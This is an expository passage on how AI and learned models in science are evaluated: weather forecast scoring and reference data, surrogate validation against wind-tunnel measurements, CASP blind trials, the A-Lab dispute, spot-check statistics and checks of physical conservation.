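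The potential CRPS measures how informative a forecast could be to someone who knew its systematic errors. It does not penalize a model for always being ten degrees too warm, so it is a poor guide for people who use the raw numbers.

### Judging only the disasters

People tend to judge forecasters after something has gone wrong. An earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people in 2009, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter (Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a general problem. If people check forecasts only after extreme events, then always predicting extremes becomes a good strategy.

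They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, where a third of the variance is predictable and the rest is chance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. Another forecaster always gives the long-run average. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
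|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but best on the extreme cases alone. An outcome usually reaches the top 5% because its predictable part was high and chance, which no forecast can predict, raised it further. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect shrinks when most of the outcome is predictable, so it should matter most for forecasts of rare events several days ahead.

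Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the extremist also has a better CRPS than the perfect forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes (0.79 against 0.96). Lerch and colleagues recommend a threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up errors only at thresholds above some high value. It scores every case, including days when nothing extreme happened, so false alarms count. The extremist then scores 0.575, against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster.

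The forecaster who knows only the long-run average scores 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one. In several simulations, weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecaster. The weighted score is good at detecting forecasters who keep raising false alarms, but less good at finding small differences between honest ones. Researchers can also select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for instance by checking every day a model predicted a storm. This is safe because the forecast is made before the outcome is known.

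Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, combined the threshold weighting with the potential CRPS to evaluate forecasts for 2020. They compared models on values above the local 99th percentile for every location, variable and forecast range. The AI models FuXi and GraphCast ranked first in 28% and 26% of the comparisons, and the physics-based model HRES in 19%. The selection of cases also helps explain a dispute about record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, scored only the cases in which a record was broken and found HRES better than the AI models.

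### Which record of the weather?

Researchers usually score global forecasts against an estimate of the atmosphere, most often ERA5, the reanalysis that most AI weather models were trained on. A network that has learned ERA5's errors scores better for repeating them, and a physics-based model that is right where ERA5 is wrong scores worse. The main alternative is ECMWF's operational analysis, which can favour HRES in the same way because HRES starts its forecasts from it. Some benchmarks score each model against its own starting data. This avoids penalising a model for differences between the two estimates, but it means the models are not all scored against the same data.

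The two estimates differ more than you might expect, given that both come from ECMWF. Wessel and colleagues counted cases of unusual heat in 2022, again meaning temperatures above the local 90th percentile, in both estimates. Only 65% of the cases in ERA5 were also in the operational analysis, and the overlap was smaller for record heat. Much of the disagreement is in the mountains, because ERA5's cells are about 31 km across and smooth out peaks and valleys that the analysis, with cells of about 9 km, can represent.

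The choice of reference data was enough to change the ranking. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts of 2020 heat extremes, a version of GenCast trained on ERA5 clearly beat ENS against ERA5 but came last of all the models against the operational analysis. The versions in operational use, which Google DeepMind had adjusted to the analysis, beat ENS at every threshold in 2022 when scored against the analysis, but had mixed results against ERA5. In both cases, the AI model did best against the data it had been trained or adjusted to match.

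Wessel and colleagues then compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The operational AI models still beat ENS, but by less. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's improvement over ENS was 24% against the analysis and 10% against the stations. The station readings are a better reference, though not a fully independent one, because ERA5 and the operational analysis both use them. A thermometer also measures the temperature at one spot, while a model predicts an average over a whole grid cell.

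Messori and colleagues describe two other cases where the reference matters. Verdicts on forecasts of tropical cyclone strength can reverse when the reference changes from ERA5 to the best track, the hurricane specialists' reconstruction. Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that FuXi did worse than HRES when both were compared with best tracks. The verdicts probably reverse because cyclones in ERA5 are too weak, so a model that also makes them too weak looks accurate against ERA5. Dahl and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that do well against ERA5 can lose their advantage when checked against weather station measurements. For winds near the ground in California, the AI models were about level with HRES and clearly worse than a detailed regional physics-based model.

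### Why the studies disagree

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather, including hybrids of the two. They attribute much of the papers' apparent disagreement to their methods. The papers differ in how rare their events are, which models they compare, which reference data and score they use, and whether they study one event or many.

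The choice of score changes the verdict on forecasts of atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts such as California's. AI models often have smaller moisture errors at each grid point than HRES, a physics-based model. But when researchers run a program that searches the forecast for whole rivers, HRES does better, because the AI models' rivers tend to be too small and too weak. Along the US West Coast, the AI model Aurora had a low RMSE but was the worst of five at detecting rivers. Neither result is definitive, since developers designed many detection programs for the output of physics-based models, which may give HRES an advantage.

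The better model sometimes depends on who uses the forecast. Olivetti and colleagues (2026) found that HRES caught more extreme events, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more valuable to users who can protect themselves cheaply, and AIFS to users for whom protection is expensive. A farmer who only has to cover some plants can tolerate more false alarms than a port that has to close.

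The review recommends starting all models from the same initial conditions, scoring them against a reference independent of every model, and using proper scores that avoid the forecaster's dilemma. It also recommends reporting results separately for events of different rarity. The independent reference is the hardest to get, because stations are unevenly spread.

### Weak baselines

A fair score can still mislead if the method to beat is poor. Standard numerical methods solve the equations of fluid flow accurately but slowly, and many researchers have tried to train neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method. By their count, 60 of them (79%) had compared their results with a weak baseline.

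They apply two rules. First, methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. Without this rule, a method could appear many times faster than itself. Second, the baseline must be an efficient method for that problem, and choosing one takes expertise.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One network that had been reported as 24 times faster was ten times slower, and another reported as 80 times faster was slightly slower. In the most cited article, the speedup fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, which is still useful. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known articles on simple problems, so the seven losses don't mean that 70% of the field's claims would fail.

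Unfavourable results were also hard to find. Of the 76 articles claiming better performance, 80% compared speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also took a random sample of 60 articles on a type of network that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers, and only 8% made such a comparison in the abstract. They regard this as evidence, though not proof, that researchers leave out comparisons that would be unfavourable to their methods.

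The review excluded weather models, so the 79% doesn't directly apply to them. Their usual baselines, HRES and ENS, are among the best physics-based forecasts. But weather services rarely publish raw output from such a model. They first correct it statistically, using its past errors at each location, and most studies leave this step out.

Wessel and colleagues fitted a simple statistical correction to ENS forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to those from 2022. For temperature three days ahead, the correction improved ENS's CRPS by 14%. WeatherNext 2 was 25% better than raw ENS and the operational GenCast 17% better, but their leads over the corrected ENS were only about 13% and 3%. Both AI models kept a clear lead on extreme heat. On the overall score, however, a weather service could have gained most of GenCast's advantage by applying this correction to ENS. Gneiting and colleagues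 point out that the AI models might also improve with a similar correction, which Wessel and colleagues did not give them.

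## Testing against physical experiments and blind trials

Engineers usually have to pay for the outcomes they check predictions against, while meteorologists get theirs almost free. A surrogate, a learned model that stands in for a physics-based one, can make thousands of predictions for less than the cost of one wind-tunnel test, so engineers need to know how much they can conclude from a few measurements.

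### Verification and validation

Engineers check a physics-based model in two steps. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether those equations match reality well enough for the intended use. *Verification and Validation*, a guide from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, describes validation as "Check if we are solving the right equations".

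Verification includes looking for programming mistakes and estimating how far the program's answer is from the unknown exact solution of its equations. Engineers often estimate this error by repeating the calculation on finer grids. Suppose the drag of a wing comes out at 262 units, then 256, then 254. The second change is a third of the first. If that pattern continues, the exact solution is about 253. The real wing may still have a different drag. If the equations model turbulence crudely, even their exact solution could be wrong by 10 units, and only a measurement would reveal the error.

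A neural network trained on examples doesn't solve the equations, so engineers have little to verify beyond ordinary software bugs, and nearly everything depends on validation. It is much cheaper to test a surrogate on held-out simulations from the physics-based model, or simulator. But this test misses part of the error:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulator) + (simulator − reality)

Held-out simulations measure only the first difference on the right. Suppose the simulator overestimates a wing's drag by 8 units. A surrogate that stays within 1 unit of the simulator gets an excellent score, although its real error is between 7 and 9. A surrogate that overestimates the drag by only 2 units would differ from the simulator by 6 and score much worse. Judging a model by its agreement with an expert has the same problem.

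Simulations contain no observations to correct the physics-based model's errors, unlike the archive that AI weather models learned from. A surrogate trained only on simulations may smooth out errors that vary randomly from one simulation to the next, but it can't detect an error they all share. Anyone who claims a surrogate is more accurate than its simulator therefore needs measurements to support the claim.

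### Allowing for errors in the measurement

Measurements have errors too. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard, V&V 20, for comparing simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer with experiments. It starts from the difference between the prediction S and the measurement D:

E = S − D

Engineers then judge E against the combined uncertainty of the comparison:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

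Here u_num is the uncertainty from solving the equations numerically, u_input is the uncertainty in the test conditions given to the model, and u_D is the uncertainty of the measurement. For example, if engineers know the angle of a wing in a wind tunnel only approximately, they will give the model a slightly wrong angle, which will change its prediction. According to the trade magazine Digital Engineering, the standard explains how to estimate input uncertainty and outlines a method for estimating experimental uncertainty.

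Aircraft engineers measure drag in counts, and an airliner in cruise has roughly 250 of them. Take a surrogate with no numerical uncertainty of its own, an input uncertainty of 3 counts and a measurement uncertainty of 4. Then u = √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5 counts. (Any numerical error in the training simulations becomes part of the surrogate's own error, which is what the test is trying to find.)

Suppose the tunnel measurement is 250 counts:

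| Model | Prediction | E | Likely model error (E ± u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 262 | 12 | 7 to 17 |
| Surrogate A | 254 | 4 | −1 to 9 |
| Surrogate B | 251 | 1 | −4 to 6 |

*Invented numbers, in drag counts.*

The simulator's error is larger than u, so the engineers have fairly good evidence that it predicts too much drag. They can't distinguish either surrogate's error from noise, because both predictions are within 5 counts of the measurement. B looks better than A, but if the true drag is 253.5 counts, A is off by 0.5 counts and B by 2.5. This experiment supports the claim that the surrogates are better than the simulator, but it can't show which surrogate is better.

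The engineers need a better experiment to rank the surrogates. If they reduce the input and measurement uncertainties to 1 count each, u falls to 1.4, and a difference of 3 counts becomes meaningful. Repeating the same test reduces only random errors. If the support that holds the wing adds 3 counts to every reading, averaging a hundred readings won't remove that error.

A poor experiment also makes it easier for a model to agree with the measurement "within uncertainty". If u were 20 counts, all three models in the table, including the simulator, would agree with the measurement. Agreement is impressive only when u is small, and engineers can easily get u wrong. MARIN warns that the sizes of the underlying errors are often unknown.

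Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, explain that the standard provides a way to estimate a model's error but no threshold for accepting it. An error of about 12 counts might be tolerable in an early sketch of an aircraft but not in a promise to an airline about fuel use. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 1 Credibility* (2025) tells engineers to ask whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use, and whether the test conditions are close enough to the real ones. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* also limits the inferred accuracy to what was measured, meaning "specified variables at specified validation points".

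### A surrogate compared with a wind tunnel

In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) at the simulation company Luminary AI tested a surrogate in both ways. The surrogate was a neural network trained on about 2,300 simulations of NASA's Common Research Model, a standard airliner shape, with variations in the wing. The simulations covered speeds from 0.70 to 0.85 times the speed of sound and wing angles from 0 to 4 degrees.

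The surrogate reproduced the lift, drag and pitching moment from computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulations almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.99. Kulkarni and colleagues then compared its predictions of air pressure on the wing with wind-tunnel measurements made with pressure-sensitive paint, a coating whose glow depends on the pressure, and the two didn't match. At Mach 0.85, the largest differences were near the suction peak, where the pressure is lowest, and behind it, where a shock wave raises the pressure abruptly. The simulated shock was increasingly out of place toward the outer wing. They conclude that "agreement with CFD does not constitute experimental validation".

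They then left the surrogate unchanged and trained a small second network to predict the measured pressures. This network received the surrogate's internal description of each patch of the wing, plus the speed and angle. The tunnel data covered nine angles at each of two speeds, and the developers held back two angles at each speed for testing. As a baseline, they estimated the pressures at those angles by interpolating between the neighbouring measurements.

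| Held-out condition | R², interpolation | R², corrected surrogate | Average error, corrected surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.70, 1.5° | 0.849 | 0.940 | 2.4% |
| Mach 0.70, 3.0° | 0.874 | 0.966 | 2.3% |
| Mach 0.85, 1.5° | 0.828 | 0.922 | 2.5% |
| Mach 0.85, 3.0° | 0.756 | 0.952 | 2.7% |

*Errors are percentages of the measured pressure range.*

The baseline matters because the held-out angles lie between measured ones, so even a crude method should do fairly well. The corrected surrogate beat the baseline every time, and by the widest margin in the condition where the shock moves fastest as the angle changes. This is good evidence that the second network learned something real about how simulation and experiment differ.

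The paint measurements come from the Common Research Model alone, so they can't show whether the correction works for the other wing shapes the surrogate covers. Part of the difference may also come from the tunnel test. A physical wing bends under load, whereas the simulated one was rigid, and the tunnel affects the flow. Kulkarni and colleagues say that their correction captures the combined effect without separating the causes. An aircraft in flight would bend differently and have no tunnel around it, so parts of the correction that improved the score could worsen predictions for real flights.

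### Blind trials

Kulkarni and colleagues held back some measurements from the second network, but they had all the results while they designed it, as developers do when they test a hurricane model on past storms. In a blind trial, participants have to submit their predictions before they see the results.

In the Sandia Fracture Challenge, which the American laboratory Sandia began in 2012, engineers had to predict how a crack would start and spread in a metal part with an unfamiliar shape. Thirteen teams took part, using methods that ranged from simple calculations to elaborate simulations, while the experimenters worked separately and kept their results confidential. The predictions differed widely. If the teams had seen the experiment first, many could have tuned their models to match it, which might have hidden the disagreement. ASME also holds sessions on shared engineering problems,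 which its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* describes as a way to compare the checking methods themselves.

The best-known blind trial of learned models is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Researchers in CASP try to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape.

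*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers before they publish a protein's structure. The organisers release only the sequence of residues, and participants submit their predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structure, without knowing who made each one. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), assessors can't compete in the part of the trial that they judge. Testing on unpublished structures matters even more for learned models than for older methods, because a model trained on public structures might have memorised the answer to a test that used them.

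The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 87.5. Unlike an average squared error, it isn't dominated by one loose end of the chain that points the wrong way.

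### From AlphaFold2 to the 2026 trial

According to CASP, participants correctly predicted the general shape, or fold, of most proteins for the first time in 2018. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, brought a larger advance in 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the best scores for each protein that year was above 90. Many predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 by then.

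Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think that most single-protein predictions have reached the limit set by errors in the experiments. Surrogates A and B were in the same situation, with errors too small for the wind tunnel to separate. The recent gains fit that explanation, since they came mostly from fewer bad predictions, while the best ones improved little. But the headline figures use the best prediction from any group for each protein, and no single group was best throughout. A biologist with a new protein doesn't know in advance which of 200 methods will do best on it, so the accuracy available in practice is somewhat lower.

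For much of CASP's history, people who could adjust their predictions by hand did better than fully automatic programs, but in 2024 an automatic server scored highest for single proteins. The computed structures were also accurate enough to help with errors in the experimental ones. An assessor suggested possible improvements to three experimental structures after comparing both them and the predictions with the original electron microscope measurements. When a prediction might be better than an expert's interpretation of an experiment, researchers have to go back to the raw data.

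Other parts of the trial still show clear failures. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the multi-chain protein complexes to high accuracy. For RNA, learned methods were no better than traditional ones, and nearly all predictions were poor unless researchers already knew a similar structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect this is mainly because there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from.

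The organisers also found that earlier trials had given participants some help by always telling them how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a biologist often wouldn't know. In 2024 they withheld that number at first, and many groups could still work it out for about 70% of the complexes, usually from related ones.

The 2026 trial concentrated on areas where learned models had done badly, such as complexes of antibodies with their targets. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their structures, which is one way to deal with not knowing which method to trust. But first place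 shows only that a team did better than its rivals, and in a hard category even the best predictions may be poor.

### Where confident predictions were wrong

AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, with scores above 90 classed as very high. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested AlphaFold2's predictions and confidence scores against X-ray experiments on protein crystals. These experiments produce a map of where the electrons are, and a specialist infers the atomic positions by fitting a model of the protein into that map.

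To find out whether AlphaFold or the specialists' published models were wrong when the two disagreed, the researchers compared both with 102 high-quality electron maps made without using the published models. The published models fitted clearly better, with an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. This counts against an earlier argument that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published models.

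Part of that gap came from whole sections of a protein being slightly shifted or bent. After the researchers corrected for this, the predictions' correlation rose to 0.67. The predicted side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from each residue, were clearly incompatible with the map in about 7% of the residues that AlphaFold had predicted with at least moderate confidence.

Some disagreement is natural, because the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore measured how much pairs of experimental structures differed when the same protein had crystallised in two forms:

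| Comparison | Median difference (ångströms) | Residues more than 2 ångströms apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold confidence above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Confidence below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score is useful because errors rise steadily as the score falls. But even where AlphaFold was most confident, one residue in ten was more than 2 ångströms from its position in the published model, twice the rate found when comparing two experimental structures. An error of that size may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug molecule into a pocket.

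These results seem to conflict with the CASP organisers' view that single-protein predictions are as good as experiments can show. Much of the conflict probably comes from what each group measured. The CASP figures take the best prediction from any group and score only the main chain, with 1 ångström as the finest threshold. Terwilliger and colleagues tested one program, examined side chains as well, and deliberately chose proteins whose structures were relatively hard to determine. The limit CASP has reached may therefore be partly due to its scoring method, and a finer test could still separate better predictions from worse ones.

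AlphaFold is also becoming part of the experiments that people use to check it. An X-ray experiment loses some of the information needed to draw the electron density map, and researchers often recover it by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which researchers started from an AlphaFold prediction. This could make the result look more like the prediction than it should, much as errors in a physics-based weather model can survive in a reanalysis. The effect seems limited so far. Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold predictions to make their maps, and the maps still showed AlphaFold's mistakes.

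### The A-Lab's disputed materials

Researchers can also run an experiment and misread the result. In November 2023, a group in Berkeley, California, announced that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The targets came from a database of computed materials, and the group had checked them against similar predictions from Google DeepMind. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how software proposes a recipe and robots mix the powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Learned models compare the X-ray pattern with those expected from known compounds and from the target, and a second program checks the fit. A run counts as a success if the software estimates that more than half of the powder is the target.

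In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had made no new materials. They found faults in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that the original paper had classed as full successes. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to count as evidence. In three cases, other researchers had already reported the compound.

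The most common fault, in 24 cases, concerned the arrangement of the atoms. The computed database lists only ordered materials, in which each element has its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same positions at random. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to contain magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which would produce extra X-ray peaks, but those peaks were missing. The atomic spacing also roughly matched that of a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, a kind of material chemists have studied for years. Five other products appeared to be known relatives of the ancient pigment Naples yellow.

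Leeman and colleagues blame a test in which the software showed only that the target could explain the X-ray pattern. The researchers also needed to rule out known compounds that could explain it equally well. For some targets, the X-ray measurement could hardly have settled the question, because elements such as tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically, so the pattern would have looked nearly the same whether they were ordered or mixed.

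Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, replied in December 2023 with additional data. Chemistry World reports that he defended the identifications but accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a 41st compound, which had been in the training data by mistake. They wrote that their claim of novelty had meant new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science".

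The corrected paper reports success on 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. These are not the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined, because the original paper had classed some of the A-Lab's products as partial successes. The correction answers part of the criticism. The re-analysis was peer reviewed, and the A-Lab group found that in each of the 36 cases only a fit that included the target was satisfactory. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. So the A-Lab probably made most of what it was asked to make, if a disordered version counts. But the corrected paper no longer claims that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials, which was the claim that drew attention in 2023.

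### How many spot checks are enough?

When each check is expensive, people usually test a small sample of predictions and trust the rest. If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent, randomly chosen checks all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 checks with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and a model that failed more often would be even less likely to pass them all. So 300 checks with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

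| Checks without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 checks, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The first row shows that four test conditions, the number in the wind-tunnel study, establish little by themselves. Engineers rely on such small tests because physics leads them to expect air pressure to change fairly smoothly from one angle to the next.

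The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but GraphCast's roughly 730 test forecasts were not. For a target where they were equivalent to only 16 independent checks, a record without failures would put the limit at about 17%, compared with 0.4% for 730 independent checks.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. In the 102 protein structures that Terwilliger and colleagues checked, AlphaFold had very high confidence in 86% of the residues, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Applying the overall error rate from the first group to the second would be far too optimistic. Checking the most suspicious predictions first is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the rest.

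Finally, the person or program doing the checking has to recognise failures. If a checker overlooks half of all failures at random, 300 clean results put the failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. If the checker always overlooks one kind of failure, as might happen with software that doesn't check whether a crystal is disordered, more checks of the same sort won't reveal it.

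## Conservation laws and physical balance as checks

The tests described so far all need an outcome, such as the weather that followed or a measurement from a wind tunnel, but people can catch some wrong predictions without one. The mass of dry air in the atmosphere hardly changes from week to week, so a ten-day forecast that ends with 1% more dry air than it started with must be wrong. Anyone can run this conservation check as soon as the forecast is finished.

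Physics-based weather models have conservation laws in their equations, though their programs may still violate them slightly. Most AI weather models have no such equations. Their developers trained them to reduce forecast error, but even small errors at each point can add up to an increase in total air or water that has no physical source.

### Measuring physical consistency

In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) put together nine measures of physical consistency and applied them to ten-day forecasts starting on each day of 2020. They compared HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, with three purely learned models (GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather) and with NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of a conventional equation solver and neural networks.

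The simplest measure is the total mass of dry air. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre, so dividing it by gravity gives the mass of that air. Subtracting the water vapour leaves the dry air:

M = Σ A · (p_s / g − W)

Here p_s is the surface pressure, g is gravity, W is the mass of water vapour above each square metre, and A is the area of a grid cell. The sum covers the whole globe. Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to M over the forecast and report the slope, which should be zero, as a percentage of the starting mass per day.

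Water vapour is harder to check, because evaporation adds it and rain removes it. They therefore compare its trend in the forecast with its trend in ERA5 over the same ten days:

water drift = trend in the forecast − trend in ERA5

They treat energy the same way, adding up the heat in the air, its potential energy, the energy stored in water vapour and the energy of the wind. These two measures use an outcome, since the ERA5 trend is only available afterwards. A typical trend for the season would probably work nearly as well, because global totals change slowly.

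Other measures test whether several predicted quantities fit together. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the effect of the earth's rotation (the Coriolis effect) nearly cancels the push from high to low pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. They often map pressure as the height at which it falls to some fixed value, and the balanced wind speed depends on how steeply that surface slopes:

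V = (g / f) · (Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the change in height over a distance Δx, and f measures the strength of the Coriolis effect, which grows with latitude. At 45 degrees, a slope of 100 metres in 1,000 km corresponds to a wind of about 9.5 metres per second. A forecast with a deep low but no strong winds around it is internally inconsistent.

Hydrostatic balance links temperature to height. The weight of the air nearly balances the upward push of pressure, and since warm air takes up more room, the distance between two pressure levels depends on the temperature between them:

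z₂ − z₁ = (R · T / g) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

R is a constant for air and T is the average temperature of the layer, with a small adjustment for moisture. A layer between 850 and 500 hectopascals that averages 0 °C is about 4.2 km thick, and each extra degree adds about 15 metres. For both balances, Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate the forecast's typical departure from the formula, then subtract ERA5's.

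They also measure effective resolution, the wavelength below which a forecast has less than half the wind energy found in ERA5. A longer wavelength means a blurrier forecast.

| Ten-day forecasts, 2020 | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
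| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 |

By the tenth day, GraphCast has gained nearly 2% too much water vapour and Pangu-Weather has lost nearly 3%. HRES also loses about 1%, even though it solves physical equations. Kasteleyn and colleagues say this is expected because weather services tune physics-based models mainly for accuracy over days, not for closed budgets over long periods.

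GraphCast creates water but has the smallest energy drift of the four, so a good result on one budget is weak evidence about another. NeuralGCM has the smallest water drift. Its dry-air result is less informative, because Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated it with surface pressures from ERA5. They left FuXi out of the budgets for lack of humidity data, but its winds drifted far out of balance with its pressures, reaching an excess geostrophic imbalance of 28.8 metres per second by day ten.

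How much a violation matters depends on what the model is used for. GraphCast's loss of dry air over ten days lowers the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals, out of nearly 1,000, which hardly affects a weather forecast. A climate simulation that lost air at the same rate would lose about a tenth of its atmosphere in ten years.

### Too balanced

A forecast of an atmosphere at rest, with flat pressure surfaces and no wind, would conserve air and energy and satisfy both balances exactly, but it would contain no weather. Real air speeds up, slows down and rises because the forces on it don't quite cancel, especially in storms and along fronts. A good forecast should therefore have about as much imbalance as the real atmosphere, which is why the measures subtract ERA5's imbalance.

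All the models in the table have a negative hydrostatic value, meaning they are closer to perfect balance than ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing in the learned models, which is consistent with GraphCast having both the blurriest forecasts and the most negative value. But Kasteleyn and colleagues also note that most of ERA5's hydrostatic imbalance comes from interpolating between heights and from fitting its model to observations, so a negative value could partly mean that a learned model hasn't reproduced ERA5's flaws.

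According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a score well above about 0.55 on its combined measure of physical consistency would suggest "overly constrained dynamics" rather than a more realistic model.

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, examined Pangu-Weather at ECMWF. The model's grid points are about 28 km apart, but its forecasts had realistic detail only down to about 500 to 700 km. The unbalanced part of the wind had also weakened more than the balanced part. Kasteleyn and colleagues found the opposite sign for Pangu-Weather's geostrophic imbalance. The two studies used different dates and methods, and the Kasteleyn study includes latitudes closer to the equator, where small errors in pressure imply large errors in the balanced wind.

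The same forecast can be too balanced in some respects and too unbalanced in others. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. The forecasts came from Bris, a Norwegian AI model with grid points 2.5 km apart over northern Europe. Bris had a lower RMSE for wind speed than the regional physics-based model, but its winds departed much further from geostrophic balance, and the mismatch grew with forecast range.

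The cause was faint noise in the predicted pressure field. If the height of a pressure surface is wrong by one metre at one grid point and right at the next, the formula turns that slope into a wind error of about 33 metres per second. A one-metre error barely affects the RMSE for the height of a surface more than five kilometres up. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged each value over a square about 32 km wide, most of the excess imbalance disappeared.

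Near the centre of the storm, Bris's winds were instead too close to balance. Pasquini and colleagues checked them against a version of the balance that allows for the air's circular path, after smoothing the pressure field. Bris's winds stayed within about 5 metres per second of balance, while the departures in the physics-based forecast and the reconstruction of the actual storm were up to three times as large. Those departures are part of how a storm develops, so Pasquini and colleagues advise against using Bris to study physical processes over time. These results come from a single storm, but the noise also appeared away from its centre.

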